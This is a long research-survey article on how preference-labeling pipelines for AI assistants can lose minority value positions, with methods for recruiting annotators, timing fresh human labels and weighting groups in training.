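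Evidence that this is already happening is limited. Qiu and colleagues used a small GPT model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority. In one run, views that began in two clusters were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. But language models vary less than people in their opinions, so simulated people may converge too easily. The researchers also studied real conversations with GPT models and found lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new versions came out, though variety rose in some cases. What people ask about is only indirect evidence of what they value.

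### Careful labels from three years ago

An old label can mislead even if it is independent of the current model. Suppose 4 percent of people sided with the family three years ago and 10 percent do now. A predictor that gives the family 4 percent would look accurate against a calibration set of old labels, and statistical correction with those labels would pull a better predictor down from 10 percent to 4. If the developer counts old labels toward the human share, that share can look high even when none of the labels are recent.

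Old labels aren't necessarily independent of language models either. By late 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had already estimated that at least a third of the workers in their study used them. An old label is therefore a useful point of comparison only if the developer knows how the annotator made it.

### Human choices from the web

Votes and shares on the web could be a low-cost source of recent human judgments, but many of them are for model outputs, and the people choosing those outputs may be another product's users. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that train on each other's curated output, where curation means keeping the outputs that users prefer. In Ferbach's analysis of a single model, curation steadily raised the reward, but with two models, more curation can lower it.

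The main experiment used two image generators and small pictures from CIFAR-10. The researchers simulated users' choices with a color score, so no people took part. One model's simulated users preferred warm colors and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model trained on 8,000 images a round, half of them real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model, raising its curated share from 50 to 60 percent. The added images raised the warm model's reward when at most 30 percent of its synthetic images came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where more of them did.

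This happens because extra curation also adds the other users' preferences. If six of every ten added images are favorites of the cool model's users, most of the added choices push the warm model away from what its own users prefer. More curation for the warm model also tended to reduce the cool model's reward when the cool model got all its curated images from the warm one.

This kind of influence can be hard to see in a developer's own tests. In another experiment, one small language model summarized long articles, another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. Each model's score barely changed on its own task but improved on the other's kind of text.

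Zhang, Wei and Zhang describe their experiments as stress tests and existence proofs, and the opposing color preferences are deliberately extreme. The results show that more human curation doesn't always help, but they don't show how often it does harm. For value labels, it matters whose choices the developer collects. Suppose another assistant's users mostly like it to follow families' wishes, and they post the answers they like. A developer who gathers these posts gets recent choices by real people, but those choices show what that assistant's users prefer among the answers it gave them. They are not fresh human labels for the developer's own items, and adding them to the human share could move the labels away from the 90–10 split in the population.

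### Keeping labels fresh

Supervised sessions, in person or by video, are the strongest protection against chatbots and automated respondents. Rilla and colleagues say that live sessions offer the highest level of verification but need far more staff time, and that recording people raises privacy concerns. A developer could save staff time by supervising only a random subset of annotators. If 500 supervised labels favored the family 10 percent of the time and a much larger unsupervised set did so 7 percent, the gap would be a little over twice its standard error. Supervision could discourage people from giving unpopular answers, which would hide the minority positions it is meant to protect.

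Cheaper measures, such as asking workers not to use a language model or disabling copy and paste, help less. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that about 30 percent of workers used a model on a summarization task, and that these measures cut this by about half. But workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer essential keywords. Workers can also get around a block on copy and paste by giving a chatbot a screenshot.

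Suggested labels are easier to deal with. An annotator can record a judgment before seeing any model output, and the developer can store later changes as a separate label. The suggestion then can't influence the first label, and the difference between the two labels shows how much it changes the annotator's judgment. Annotators probably lose little time this way, since suggestions saved no time in Schroeder's experiment. This method doesn't stop annotators from consulting a chatbot privately.

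Developers can also record how each label was made, including its date, whether the annotator saw model output, whether anyone supervised the session, and what AI use the annotator reported. Kanabar and Gastpar's result on unmarked samples shows how much information a developer can lose without such records. Among the 44 researchers in the Velutharambath survey who had noticed model-written answers, 12 kept some with a flag and 6 kept some with no special treatment. Nine had learned of AI use because workers told them. But 17 had rejected submissions, and such penalties give workers a reason not to report AI use.

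None of these measures helps with views that a model has already shaped. To look for that influence, a developer needs older labels with dates, and has to ask new people to judge the same questions and answers. If support for the family has fallen from 10 to 7 percent, the cause could be the assistant, the news, or a different mix of annotators, and the comparison can't show which. Comparing heavy and light users of AI may help, although they probably differ in other ways too.

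### Changing one's mind for good reasons

The fall from 10 to 7 percent might not be a loss. Someone who sided with the family might learn from an assistant how patients felt when relatives kept a prognosis from them, and reasonably change their mind. People change their views after talking to a doctor or reading a book, and we don't regard their new judgments as contaminated. If people have really given up a position, its decline in the labels doesn't count as narrowing. A developer who treated the old labels as correct would be preserving a view its holders had abandoned.

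It is hard to tell from a label whether people have good reasons for a new view, and their impression of having learned something is weak evidence that they do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also just as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

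A better test would randomly assign people to assistants with opposite leanings, or to no assistant. If each group moves toward its own assistant's view, the assistants' leanings explain the difference between the groups. If both groups move the same way, good reasons are a more plausible explanation, though the assistants may share a bias. Researchers could then correct any false claims and ask people again some weeks later, without the assistant. A change that lasts through both steps looks more like a considered judgment than the assistant's influence, and the same distinction matters for reflected labels.

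This test would be expensive. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support for the family from 10 to 8 percent on one question. A developer could spread the test over many questions and look for an average shift toward the assistant's answers, but that would not show which changes people had good reasons for.

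## Returning to underrepresented groups

Fresh human labels can preserve a minority position only if the developer asks someone who holds it. If a share p of people hold a position, the chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For this chance to reach 95 percent, the developer needs 29 people if 10 percent hold the position, 99 if 3 percent do, and 299 if 1 percent do. The number needed is approximately 3 divided by p.

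Including only one person who holds a minority view doesn't help much, because a single dissenting label looks just like a mistake. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least five people who side with the family on the prognosis question, a developer has to ask 89 people. It needs about that many for each such question, not 89 in total.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to reach small groups. A random sample of 500 people contains about 25 members of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. If 10 percent of the group side with the family, the developer can expect to find two or three of them, with a 7 percent chance of finding none. If only 3 percent do, the chance of finding none rises to 47 percent. Reaching 500 members of the group would take a random sample of about 10,000 people, so it makes more sense to recruit members directly.

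### Community Alignment

The best-documented attempt to do this for preference labels is Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). Through a labeling company, they hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and collected 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators chose which of four answers they personally thought was best.

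The team wanted annotators in each country to resemble that country's generative AI users in age, gender, education and ethnicity. The labeling company could usually invite the right mix of people, but the mix who did the work was different. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The instructions were in English everywhere, which may have made it harder to recruit less educated people outside the United States.

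The first wave of collection ran in April and May 2025. A second, in September and October, targeted the groups that the first had missed. Zhang and colleagues report demographic figures only for the two waves combined, so it isn't clear how much the second helped. Even with the second wave, 69 percent of the Indian annotators were men.

They then used an algorithm to select 2,215 annotators whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity was within 10 percentage points of the targets in every country, and mostly within 5. In this balanced subset, the share of men in India falls to 54 percent, and the share of French annotators over 55 rises from 8 to 17 percent. But balancing leaves out 39 percent of the annotators, and the team had to give up on matching education. In the American subset, 41 percent had at least some graduate education and only 9 percent had no more than a secondary education.

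Before building the dataset, the team surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of five countries, about everyday requests such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For most requests, three of the four answers people could choose from varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. The researchers scored people by the answers they chose and 21 language models by the answers they wrote.

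People's scores varied widely within every country, but in English nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of people had scores in the range that the models covered. That figure probably understates how many people are content with what models write, because it leaves out all cases where people chose the fourth answer, an ordinary one from Llama 3.3. Americans chose that answer 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. The researchers excluded it because it often gave people a second secular or self-expressive option. The models date from early 2025 or before.

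For a labeling pipeline, the more important finding is that the answers annotators choose from often leave out some values. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average, and one reflecting survival values 30 percent of the time. A developer can therefore recruit someone with a minority position and still fail to record that position. If both answers to the prognosis question favor telling the patient, someone who sides with the family can only pick the gentler one, and their label then counts as support for telling the patient.

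To fix this, the team asked one model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values," which raised the two figures to 60 and 53 percent. In an experiment, a small Llama model trained on these varied sets gave more traditional answers than its original version 81 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when trained on answers from 21 different models. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn but doesn't measure how many people have it.

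### PRISM and PLURAL

Those answers from 21 models came from PRISM, an earlier dataset with wider geographic reach. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people. Participants talked with the models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers from 1 to 100.

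PRISM's sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English. Each person also wrote their own questions, so every question has only one annotator. PRISM therefore shows well what people bring up and how they judge the replies, but not how a population divides on a question. Community Alignment improves on this with 2,582 questions that have at least ten annotators each, though a view held by 10 percent of people would still be missing from about 35 percent of questions with exactly ten.

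Kirk and colleagues collected all their data in a single month in late 2023, so a developer who uses the labels today is using judgments that are almost three years old.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cost of recruitment by starting from existing surveys. The Integrated Values Survey covers nationally representative samples from 92 countries, with about 157,000 people interviewed between 2017 and 2022. For the first release, the researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national mix of sex, age and education. They gave language models each person's demographic details and answers to a group of related questions. The models then wrote realistic requests for advice, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

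By the definitions used here, these are predicted labels based on old human answers, not fresh human labels. The survey respondents never saw the requests or the replies, so a model estimated the judgment on every item. The difference could matter on the prognosis question. A model could reasonably infer that a respondent who told an interviewer that family is very important in life would respect the family's wish, but plenty of people who care deeply about their families would want the patient told. The prompt also told the models to take sides, so a mild leaning in the survey can become a firm position in the dataset.

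For predicted labels, though, the generated comparisons keep a lot of variety. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89 percent of the time using the survey answers and 78 percent using the generated comparisons, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The comparisons also preserved differences between people within a country well. Most of the loss came later, when Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each country with DPO. Those models kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries.

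A sample of 100 people can closely match a country's demographics and still miss rare views. If 1 percent of the population holds a view, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody in the sample holds it. The full survey would be much less likely to miss such views, and most of its answers predate ChatGPT, so they could help a developer decide which positions to look for when recruiting people for new labels.

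### Recruiting by group and by position

All three projects set their targets by demographic group. This helps when a view is much more common in one group than in others. If people who side with the family are equally common in every group, twenty annotators who match the census perfectly have the same 12 percent chance of including nobody on the family's side as twenty people chosen at random.

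In Community Alignment, balancing the sample on demographic groups didn't balance it on political positions. The researchers asked about political orientation but didn't balance on it. In the full American sample, 17 percent of annotators leaned right and 33 percent leaned left. In the subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, the figures were 15 and 34 percent, so meeting the demographic targets made the imbalance slightly larger. Some of the imbalance may reflect the political leanings of AI users, who were the target population, and 26 percent of the full sample didn't place themselves on the scale. But the demographic tables alone would give readers no reason to suspect an imbalance.

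A position can be missing altogether if the people who hold it don't take part. A group of Italian annotators could meet every quota for age and gender without including anyone who can't read English. Willingness to join can also depend on the position itself. The Pew Research Center suggested in *Confronting 2016 and 2020 Polling Limitations* that Trump supporters may be slightly less likely than others to join its US survey panel.

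Smaller demographic categories do little to solve this. Dividing 500 people by two genders, four age bands and five ethnicities leaves about 12 in each category, and there is a 28 percent chance that none of those 12 holds a view held by 10 percent of that category. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that demographic labels are best used to define and audit the population a developer wants to represent, not to assume what its members think.

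The alternative is to recruit people by what they think. A developer could put one short screening question to a large pool, then invite those who give the minority answer to do the longer task. PRISM's task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. At that length and rate, giving the full task to 500 people would cost £5,250. Screening all 500 for one minute each would cost £75 and find about 50 who side with the family, and giving those 50 the full task would cost another £525.

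People make mistakes on screening questions, and these mistakes matter more for rarer positions. If everyone has a 5 percent chance of clicking the wrong answer, about 70 of the 500 will pass the screen, and a third of them won't hold the position. For a 3 percent position, nearly two thirds of those who pass won't hold it. Asking a second question a few days later removes most of the false matches if the errors are independent. The developer should also hide which answer qualifies, or people will give it to get the work.

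Open-ended questions can find positions that screening misses because nobody thought to ask about them. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory study with about 200 people per country on Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on each other's. If none of the prepared answers suited them, participants could describe a better one. Someone might reply to the prognosis question that the assistant should first ask the patient how much they want to know, a position that neither answer A nor answer B represents. A sample of 200 people has an 87 percent chance of including at least one person who holds a position held by 1 percent of the population, though that person still has to write it down.

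Where a developer recruits also affects which positions it finds. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends defining the target population first, then combining quotas with several recruitment channels. For the prognosis question, these could include hospices, religious congregations and immigrant associations as well as an online platform. Members of such organizations may hold firmer views than others who share their position, so their labels are good evidence that a position exists but poor evidence of how common it is. The same is true of labels from people who pass a screen, so the developer still needs a random sample to decide how much weight these labels should get in training.

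### When to ask again

People's views and the labels in a loop can change at very different speeds. With the earlier shrink factor of 0.8, a predictor that trains only on the last round's predicted labels reduces a 10 percent position to about 5 percent after three rounds and to 0.7 percent after twelve. A developer that retrains every month and collects human labels once a year would reach 0.7 percent before asking anyone again. It is therefore better to set the interval between human label collections in training rounds than in months.

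Collecting judgments at fixed intervals doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If each collection draws new people at random, it can detect changes in the population's views as well as in the predictor. It misses changes that reverse between collections, and small samples miss most other changes. A developer needs about 1,350 people in each collection to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support for the family from 10 to 7 percent, and about 430 for a fall from 10 to 5 percent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that it also takes on the order of 1,000 judgments to reliably distinguish a 54–46 split from an even one.

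A developer can instead collect new labels only when it measures drift in the predicted ones. This spends money where the predictor has visibly changed, and the developer can respond after a single round. But the drift check compares predictions with human labels the developer already has, so it misses changes in people's views when the predictor still matches the old labels. It also can't detect the loss of a position that was missing from the old labels.

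Of these approaches, only returning to the same people can show who changed their mind. It also rules out differences that arise only because two independent samples contain different people. But people often contradict themselves without changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. Even when they had first called one answer much better, they chose it again only 74 percent of the time.

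That level of agreement is what we'd expect if everyone had a fixed preference and each answer had a 20 percent chance of being reversed. On the prognosis question, 26 percent of people would then appear to side with the family in each session, instead of the true 10 percent. Of those who did so in the first session, 62 percent would switch in the second, although nobody had changed their mind. Moral judgments may well be steadier than preferences between chatbot replies, and ten people is a tiny sample, but PRISM contains similar cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and at 54. A developer with a panel should therefore ask some members again after a few days, and count only switching above the rate seen in that retest as change.

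Panels also lose members, which can look like a narrowing of views. Suppose 10 percent of a panel sides with the family and the rest would tell the patient. If 40 percent of the family's side and 20 percent of the others drop out between each wave and the next, the family's side falls to 4.5 percent of the panel after three such losses, without anyone changing their mind. Replacing the people who left with others of the same age and gender won't fix this if the replacements hold the majority view. Survey organizations recruit regularly to make up for losses. Pew added new members to its panel about once a year between 2014 and 2020, and *Do They Exist?* (Pineau, Bilgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar practice at AmeriSpeak, another American panel.

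The other worry is that repeated questions change people's answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, tested this on Pew's panel during the 2020 election campaign. For 11 months, they asked 1,000 members nothing about news and media and invited 10,855 others to six more surveys on the subject. Afterwards, 57 percent of the first group said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50 percent of the second. Amaya and colleagues think people exaggerate less as they come to trust the survey, but they acknowledge that fatigue could also explain the difference. Across all their analyses, they found no sign that conditioning had biased estimates of party support or voting, though joining the panel slightly increased voter registration.

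This is more reassuring about general survey panels than about a labeling panel, because Pew's surveys vary in topic and its panelists don't spend hours reading a chatbot's answers. *Panel Conditioning* (2023), a research brief from NORC, which runs AmeriSpeak, predicts stronger effects in studies that return to the same people repeatedly. Labelers who see the prognosis question every few months may think about it more than other people do, and the model's answers may influence them, in which case even their recent labels would not be independent.

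A developer can check for panel conditioning by replacing part of the panel at each wave and comparing newcomers with returning members, as Pew did. If the two groups differ after adjusting for who dropped out, conditioning is a likely cause. For most pipelines, a sensible timetable would combine a small random sample in every training round with a partly replaced panel once or twice a year. It would use drift alarms to schedule a collection earlier, but never to cancel one.

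### Burden and pay

All of this means more work for people in small groups. If a developer wants as many labels from a group that makes up 5 percent of its annotators as from everyone else combined, each member has to do 19 times as much work. Community Alignment, for example, has only about 50 Indian annotators over 55, and a developer who returned to them every few months would soon exhaust their patience. Some would leave, and the labels would increasingly represent the few who stayed. Losing an annotator matters more in a small group than in the majority because each member supplies a larger share of the group's labels.

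The subject matter can also be a burden. People who have nursed a dying parent may have the most to say about the prognosis question but be the least willing to answer twenty versions of it. A developer could limit how often it contacts anyone, let people skip questions without losing pay, and share labels between projects so that each one doesn't have to approach the same group. More labels from the same person are also a poor substitute for labels from more people. One annotator in Community Alignment completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. A developer could learn a lot about that person's views from those conversations, but little about how many others share them.

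Pay varied widely across these projects. Prolific participants earned £9 an hour for PRISM and $8 for judging the models trained on PLURAL, while Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90, depending on their country and education. If the higher rates went to people with more education, as is common in this kind of work, the project paid least to the people it found hardest to recruit. A flat rate would avoid that. Extra money for small groups may be better spent on technical help, translation or a bonus for returning than on a higher price per label. Whatever the rate, it should not depend on which answer a person gives, because a premium for siding with the family would attract people who don't actually side with it.

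Quality checks can also undo careful recruitment. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators, some for failing attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the request. These tests catch carelessness without penalizing unusual opinions. The team also removed people whose written explanations, which had to be in English, repeatedly seemed poor. A reviewer who reads Hindi or Portuguese would judge more fairly whether annotators who label in that language had thought about the question.

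## Quotas and weights for minority positions in training

A developer who has recruited people with a minority position still has to make sure their labels influence training. If 50 of 1,000 labels come from a small group, ordinary training gives those labels 5 percent of the influence. The developer can reserve part of each training batch for them, give each one a higher weight in the loss, or change the training objective to favor whichever group the model performs worst on.

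### Reserved shares and weights

Models train on small sets of comparisons, called batches, and adjust slightly after each batch. Suppose the group's 50 labels, out of 1,000, should have 20 percent of the influence. With a quota, the developer draws a fifth of every batch from the group's labels. With weights, the developer draws batches at random and multiplies the loss on each of the group's labels by 4 and the loss on each of the other 950 by 0.84.

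Quotas and weights have the same effect on average, but weights make training less steady from batch to batch. A random batch of 64 comparisons contains about three from the group, and one batch in 27 contains none, so the heavily weighted labels influence some batches much more than others. A quota puts 12 or 13 in every batch, but it also uses each of the 50 labels four times while the model trains on 1,000 comparisons, and a flexible model may start to memorize them.

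If 10 percent of the group side with the family on the prognosis question, like everyone else, neither method changes anything. Suppose instead that 20 of the group's 50 labels side with the family and 80 of the other 950 do. Raising the group's influence to 20 percent then moves the family's side from 10 to 14.7 percent, and the reward gap between the answers shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.8. If the group is a fifth of the population, 14.7 percent is the right figure. If the group is 5 percent of the population, the unweighted figure was already right, and the developer has made a policy choice to give the group's views extra influence, which may be defensible.

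### What weights do to precision

Unequal weights make a set of labels less informative. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 1,474, so the effective sample size is about 680. The developer has given up the equivalent of about 320 labels to change the group's influence. The formula assumes that labels vary about as much in one group as in another.

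The estimate of the group's own view still rests on 50 people. If 40 percent of them side with the family, the standard error of that figure is about 7 points. Weighting can't reduce that error, but collecting more labels from the group can. With 500 labels from the group and 500 from everyone else, weighted back to 5 and 95 percent, the effective sample size for the whole population is only about 550, but the standard error for the group falls to about 2 points.

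Weights also can't restore a position that nobody voiced. If 3 percent of the group hold some third view, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 50 hold it, which would leave no labels for that view to weight.

### Correcting the sample in every round

In a labeling loop, a developer can set a quota for each position and reapply it each round to keep losses from building up. Suppose 10 percent of labels favor the family's side and 90 percent favor telling the patient, but the predictor reduces the family's share to 8 percent. The developer can restore the original split by resampling the predicted labels so that each one for the family counts 1.25 times and each one for telling the patient counts slightly less than once.

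Delaying the correction makes it much worse. After twelve rounds without one, the family's side is down to 0.7 percent of labels. Each remaining label would have to count about 15 times, and a set of 1,000 would have only seven labels for that position. If the predictor always gives its most likely label, no labels for that side remain to resample after one round.

Corrective sampling needs a target, which has to come from fresh human labels. Like statistical correction, it fixes only each position's overall share. If the predictor assigns labels favoring the family to the wrong questions, weighting those labels more heavily gives its mistakes more influence in training.

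*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) gives a reason to correct on a schedule instead of waiting for visible problems. As language models were repeatedly trained on synthetic biographies, gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of model collapse appeared, even while perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was improving. The effect was strongest when models trained on their own output. The study concerned demographic gaps in generated text, not minority positions in value labels, but a developer who monitors only general quality could miss problems with either.

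### Protecting the worst-served group

Fixed weights require someone to choose them. Two methods from 2024 instead adjust each group's influence during training according to how well the model serves that group.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first groups annotators by their choices. The algorithm assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains all of that person's labels, retrains each model on the labels from its assigned annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of training the assistant, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the assistant to raise that group's reward.

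The sorting step suits minority positions because it needs no demographic information. It can group people who side with families across many questions, whatever their age or ethnicity. But the developer has to choose the number of groups in advance, and a position held by few people may not get its own group.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 played annotators with two different sets of preferences. As the ratio of majority to minority annotators went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70 to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing, while its accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 67 to 72 percent. An assistant trained with the new method beat the starting model 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60 percent by the other's. An assistant trained with a single reward model learned at 10:1 beat it 55 and 45 percent of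 the time, respectively.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the method seems to have learned its two reward models from evenly sized groups. A single reward model trained at a 1:1 ratio scored 56 and 52 percent, so a fairer estimate is that the method gained 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. The gains were between 1 and 3 points on two other pairs of groups, and the tests used only 50 prompts.

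The preferences in a smaller experiment were also easy to reconcile. Four fifths of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and one fifth wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But the assistant must either tell the patient or not. Suppose each side scores its preferred answer 1 and the other 0, and the assistant tells the patient with probability a. The two average rewards are a and 1 − a, and the lower of them is highest when a is one half, so the assistant would tell half of all patients, even if only 1 percent of people sided with the family.

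Even that result depends on a scale that preference labels don't supply. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every score in a Bradley-Terry model changes none of its predicted choices. If the family's side had scores that were all 1 point lower, it would never score higher than the other side, and the assistant would maximize the lower of the two rewards by following the family every time. A developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale first, and the choice of scale can decide the outcome.

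*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds similar protection into DPO, so it needs no separate reward models. Each group has a weight. After each comparison, the algorithm raises the weight of the group that supplied it. The increase grows with the model's loss and is adjusted for the group's size. The algorithm then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Groups on which the model keeps doing badly therefore gain influence. The prompt also states which group a label came from, so the model can learn to answer groups differently.

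On simulated data, this method always did better for the worst-served group than fixed weights based on group size. The difference was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, the fixed weights had no effect.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The worst-served country did better than with ordinary training, and the gap between countries narrowed. But for each question, the researchers marked a country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. If 10 percent of people in every country sided with the family, their answer would never be marked as the winner, so the experiment shows how to protect countries but not minority positions within them.

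A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree, rather than because the model serves them badly. In the small group, 40 percent side with the family, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. If the model can't see who belongs to which group, minimizing the worst group's loss makes it predict 40 percent support for the family, the small group's own split. That prediction is the best possible for the small group, but still leaves it with a loss of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for everyone else. Because the small group's loss is still higher, the other 95 percent of people have no influence on the result. If the developer first subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss any model could reach for that group, the prediction becomes about 23 percent. Estimating that lowest loss requires repeated human labels on the same items.

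Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst case can make the average worse. They offer a setting that balances the two, but don't say how to choose it.

Later methods extend these ideas. *TPO* (2026) guards against changes in people's preferences, in the prompts, and in the weights of the groups. Ordinary DPO can widen the margin between two answers indefinitely, and *TPO*'s protection against changed preferences prevents this. On the prognosis question, that would stop the assistant from abandoning answer B completely, though it wouldn't show how many people want it. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies a different training method, which normalizes rewards within groups of answers, to treat people with different preferences more equally.

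### Alternating between two rewards

Repeated selection by a single reward drives out minority answers, as Ferbach and colleagues showed. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, by Falahati and colleagues, proves that a loop can keep them if it alternates between two rewards. The theorem concerns generated outputs, such as images or an assistant's answers, and not value labels. A round works as follows:

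1. The current model produces a large pool of candidates.
2. The pipeline picks the minority's reward, r₁, with probability q, and otherwise the majority's reward, r₂.
3. It selects one candidate with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's score under that reward.
4. After many such selections, the next model learns to reproduce the selected outputs exactly.

With enough candidates, a round multiplies the probability of each output by

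q × e^(r₁)/Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^(r₂)/Z₂

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the current model's outputs. Dividing by Z₁ protects the minority, because Z₁ falls when outputs that score well under r₁ become rare, and the few that remain get a bigger boost. Suppose answer B has fallen to a fraction a of all answers, and r₁ strongly favors B over A. The multiplier for B is then q/a, so its new share is q. If q is 0.10, B returns to 10 percent in a single round, however rare it was, as long as it hadn't vanished.

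In practice each reward also gives some credit to the other side's outputs, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. The leakage factor κ₁ is an upper limit on how much r₁ boosts the majority's outputs relative to the minority's own, and κ₂ is the same for r₂ in reverse. In the long run, the minority's share of outputs lies between

(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

with the lower bound set to zero if it is negative. With q at 0.10 and both factors at 0.05, the minority keeps between 5.3 and 10.5 percent. With q at 0.02, the lower bound is zero and the theorem no longer guarantees that the minority survives.

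These bounds allow large losses. If each reward gives the same score to all outputs on a side, the update formula determines the exact result, which is 5.8 percent in the first case. In the second, the minority's outputs disappear, falling by more than half each round once they are rare. When the two leakage factors both equal κ, the minority survives only if q is greater than κ/(1 + κ). This threshold is also the chance that someone with the minority's reward would pick the other side's answer in a single comparison. With the familiar reward gap of 2.2, it is 10 percent. So if 10 percent of people side with the family and q matches their share, but each of them would pick the other answer one time in ten, their position still slowly disappears.

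The size of the candidate pool matters just as much. Suppose q is 0.10, there is no leakage, and the pipeline selects from only two candidates. Selecting by the minority's reward can yield answer B only if at least one of the two is B. After one round, B falls from 10 to 2.8 percent, the same drop as under a single reward with a gap of 2.2. To keep B from disappearing, the pipeline needs more than 1/q candidates per selection, which is 10 here. With 20, B settles at about 8.2 percent. Alternating rewards therefore does little for a minority of this size when the pipeline selects from pairs.

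The theorem also assumes that the outputs each side likes best don't overlap, that the model produces some of both at the start, and that all other outputs become less common in every round. The last condition rules out a popular compromise, such as first asking the patient how much they want to know, unless the developer treats it as a third region. Most importantly for a labeling loop, the theorem assumes that the two rewards are fixed and represent people's preferences correctly, but a real loop retrains its reward models on predicted labels. If r₁ drifts toward the majority's view, using it for 10 percent of selections doesn't protect the minority's view.

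In a numerical test with two well-separated peaks, the minority region kept 9.0 to 9.5 percent at q = 0.1. The minority fared much worse when Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, using two rewards that each favored one category. They measured variety by entropy, which would be about 0.33 for a 90–10 mix of two categories. At q = 0.1 it was 0.01, so at most about 0.1 percent of the images were outside the dominant category. Variety also nearly vanished at 0.2 and 0.3, and recovered only at 0.4 and 0.5. The generator's imperfect training and the limited pool may explain the difference from the theory, but the image results are still poor evidence that alternating rewards protects a 10 percent minority in practice.

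The closest test to ordinary assistant training trained a small Qwen model for 30 rounds, using a helpfulness reward and a safety reward equally often. The model's wording stayed more varied than with either reward alone, but a 50–50 mix is weak evidence about minority positions. Another image experiment mixed three rewards, all general measures of image quality. When the researchers left one out, the variance of that reward's scores fell to roughly the level seen with a single reward. A preference that nobody puts into the mix gets no protection, and weights have the same limit.

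### How much a minority position should count

Falahati and colleagues let q be either a group's share of the population or a policy choice. The mathematics doesn't determine which it should be, and researchers disagree. The table shows how often the assistant would tell the patient under each of four rules, if each side scores its preferred answer 1 and the other 0.

| Rule | 10% side with the family | 1% side with the family |
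|---|---|---|
| Maximize average satisfaction | 100% | 100% |
| Count positions in proportion | 90% | 99% |
| Count positions equally | 50% | 50% |
| Protect the worst off | 50% | 50% |

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues for representing groups in proportion to their size and proposes a method that needs no group labels. The method must estimate from pooled comparisons how many people hold each set of preferences. The paper concedes that this problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that very different populations can produce nearly the same data. If 10 percent side with the family on the prognosis and 10 percent do so on a question about a teenager, pooled labels don't show whether they are the same people.

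Bargaining theory also supports a proportional split. The weighted Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of its weight. In this example the product is a^0.9 × (1 − a)^0.1, which is largest when a is 0.9. Falahati and colleagues prove the general version and show that their loop approaches this split as leakage disappears. But for an assistant in a hospital, a proportional rule amounts to a lottery in which one family in ten gets its wish, and few people on either side would call that a fair compromise.

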